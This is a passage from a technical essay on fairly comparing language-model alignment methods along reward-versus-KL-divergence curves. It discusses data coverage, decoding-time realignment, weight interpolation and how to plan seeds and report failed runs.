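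Real training methods don't always find the best policy, and they usually optimise a proxy, so their gold-reward curves may not be concave. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n equation is concave throughout. Their reinforcement-learning equation is concave until the drift is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, after which the fall slows. Concavity is therefore a reasonable working assumption while a curve is still rising smoothly.

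A sudden improvement breaks the assumption. For example, a model might start checking its own work and solve many more problems than before. In the altered version of Wahi's example, a line through two runs during the decline would have ruled out the later recovery.

Like the concave envelope, the line has to be drawn against KL divergence itself. On a square-root axis, the runs at 4 and 9 nats would give a ceiling of 74.8% at 20 nats instead of 79.2%. For a rising curve, that lower ceiling requires a stronger assumption than the mixing argument supports.

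### Adding the missing runs

Measuring the missing range directly is better than relying on any of these bounds. A weaker drift penalty or longer training will usually extend an offline method's curve, but the dataset may contain little information about the responses the model gives at higher drift.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem with a coverage coefficient, the average of p(y)/q(y) over responses y from the trained policy p, where q is the reference policy that generated the dataset. The more often p gives responses that q rarely gives, the larger the coefficient and the more data a method needs to learn p reliably.

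The average of a ratio is at least e raised to the average of its logarithm, so the coefficient is at least e^K. This lower bound is about 3,000 at 8 nats and 8.9 million at 16 nats, so a dataset may be far too small to show which policies at 16 nats are good.

The usual KL penalty doesn't solve this. In theory, methods that rely on it may need data that cover every policy the model could learn. Huang and colleagues designed χPO, a small change to DPO with a stronger penalty, so that the data need to cover only the policy it is compared with well. Fresh feedback on the model's own responses also helps, but it costs more to collect and makes an offline method online or semi-online.

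Researchers can also move along a curve without retraining. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, combine the reference policy with one trained model while generating text. In theory, if p is the best policy at penalty β, the best policy at penalty β/λ is proportional to

q(y) · ( p(y)/q(y) )^λ

Here λ is a setting for generating text, not the penalty strength it stood for earlier. A λ between 0 and 1 gives a policy between the reference and the trained model, and a λ above 1 goes past the trained model. In the yes-or-no example, where the reference policy gives "yes" half the time and the trained model 90% of the time, λ = 0.5 gives "yes" 75% of the time at 0.13 nats, and λ = 2 gives it about 99% of the time at 0.63 nats. Applying the formula to whole responses is impractical, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time, which is an approximation.

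They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model at β = 0.1, then used values of λ from 0.5 to 10 to imitate penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. For comparison, they trained a separate model at each penalty. A PaLM 2 model judged responses to 1,000 prompts, and the imitated and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1. In both cases, a weaker penalty than the original would work better.

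The approximation doesn't always extend that far. At λ = 10, a chat model began to produce incoherent text. At λ = 5, a model that had to rewrite arguments as natural prose copied them word for word and added stray fragments. A large λ multiplies any error in the trained model's log-probability ratios, so small errors can become serious. Liu and colleagues compared the models by penalty strength, so a researcher plotting such points on a trade-off curve has to measure the drift at each one.

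This method is safer for filling gaps at low drift than at high drift. In case 3, B has no run at 2 nats, but we could get a point there by interpolating its 4-nat model. To get a point for A at 16 nats, we would have to extrapolate well past its last run.

Generating text this way takes twice the time and memory because both models have to run. Combining the models' weights avoids this, but Liu and colleagues found that it reduced performance. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that averaging weights often works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to lie in one region of good solutions, with no bad region between them.

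Interpolating between the weights of two trained policies isn't guaranteed to produce adequate compromises between them. *LEMUR* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated running robot in which two policies started from the same weights and were then trained on different teachers' preferences. The policies with interpolated weights didn't give adequate compromises.

One can also extrapolate a model's weights. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) does this from two checkpoints without further training, and tunes the step size. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) tries steps both towards and away from the pre-trained model, and keeps a step only if it improves validation accuracy. Neither method uses KL divergence to set the step size, and equal steps in weights needn't produce equal changes in drift.

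Whether the new points belong on the original curve depends on how researchers obtained them.

| Way of adding points | Does the method stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Weaker penalty or longer training | Yes, with different settings |
| Fresh feedback on the model's own responses | No, if the original method was offline |
| Combining two models while generating | Training is the same, but the system costs more to run |
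| Interpolating or extrapolating weights | No, because the final model didn't come from training alone |

A developer may be happy to use any of these systems, but a plot should mark their points separately, and a fair comparison should offer the same extension to the other method where possible. Realignment can also help find a promising penalty with little compute. Retraining at that penalty then gives a point that clearly belongs to the original method.

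### Planning a fair comparison

A comparison should start with the range that matters to the developer. If the limit on drift could be anywhere from 4 to 16 nats, the researchers should state that range, and how they will measure drift, before they see the results. They should then aim some runs with each method slightly above 16 nats, so that neither curve needs extrapolating at the top of the range.

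The plan also needs a rule for a method that can't reach 16 nats, as best-of-n usually can't. A sensible rule is to use the method's best result within the limit, since a developer could do the same.

Both methods should get the same tuning effort, measured in runs or in compute. The researchers should say which measure they used, because the choice can affect which method is favoured. The methods don't need the same settings, and a pilot sweep can find the penalties, learning rates and training lengths that take each one across the range. The researchers should choose the final settings on one set of prompts and use new seeds and new prompts for the comparison.

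Most of the new seeds should go near the two ends of the range, with a few in the middle to check for a reversal. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting a true difference of 0.10 with 80% probability takes about six seeds per method at each end, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about seventeen. If a checkpoint from the same run can supply the point at 4 nats, the researchers don't need a separate run for each end.

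The plot should show the individual runs as well as any fitted curve. He et al., for example, drew quadratic curves through their results and marked DAR's peak on the fitted curve, so the marked peak may not match the score of any actual run.

Failed runs belong in the results too. Suppose a method is trained with five seeds at a target of 16 nats, and three runs score 0.75 while two collapse to zero. The average is 0.45 with the failures and 0.75 without them. A developer who can test several models and discard the bad ones may care more about the higher figure, but one who can train only once needs to know about the 40% failure rate. If a curve still stops early, the researchers should say whether the method couldn't go further, the runs failed, or nobody tried to extend it.
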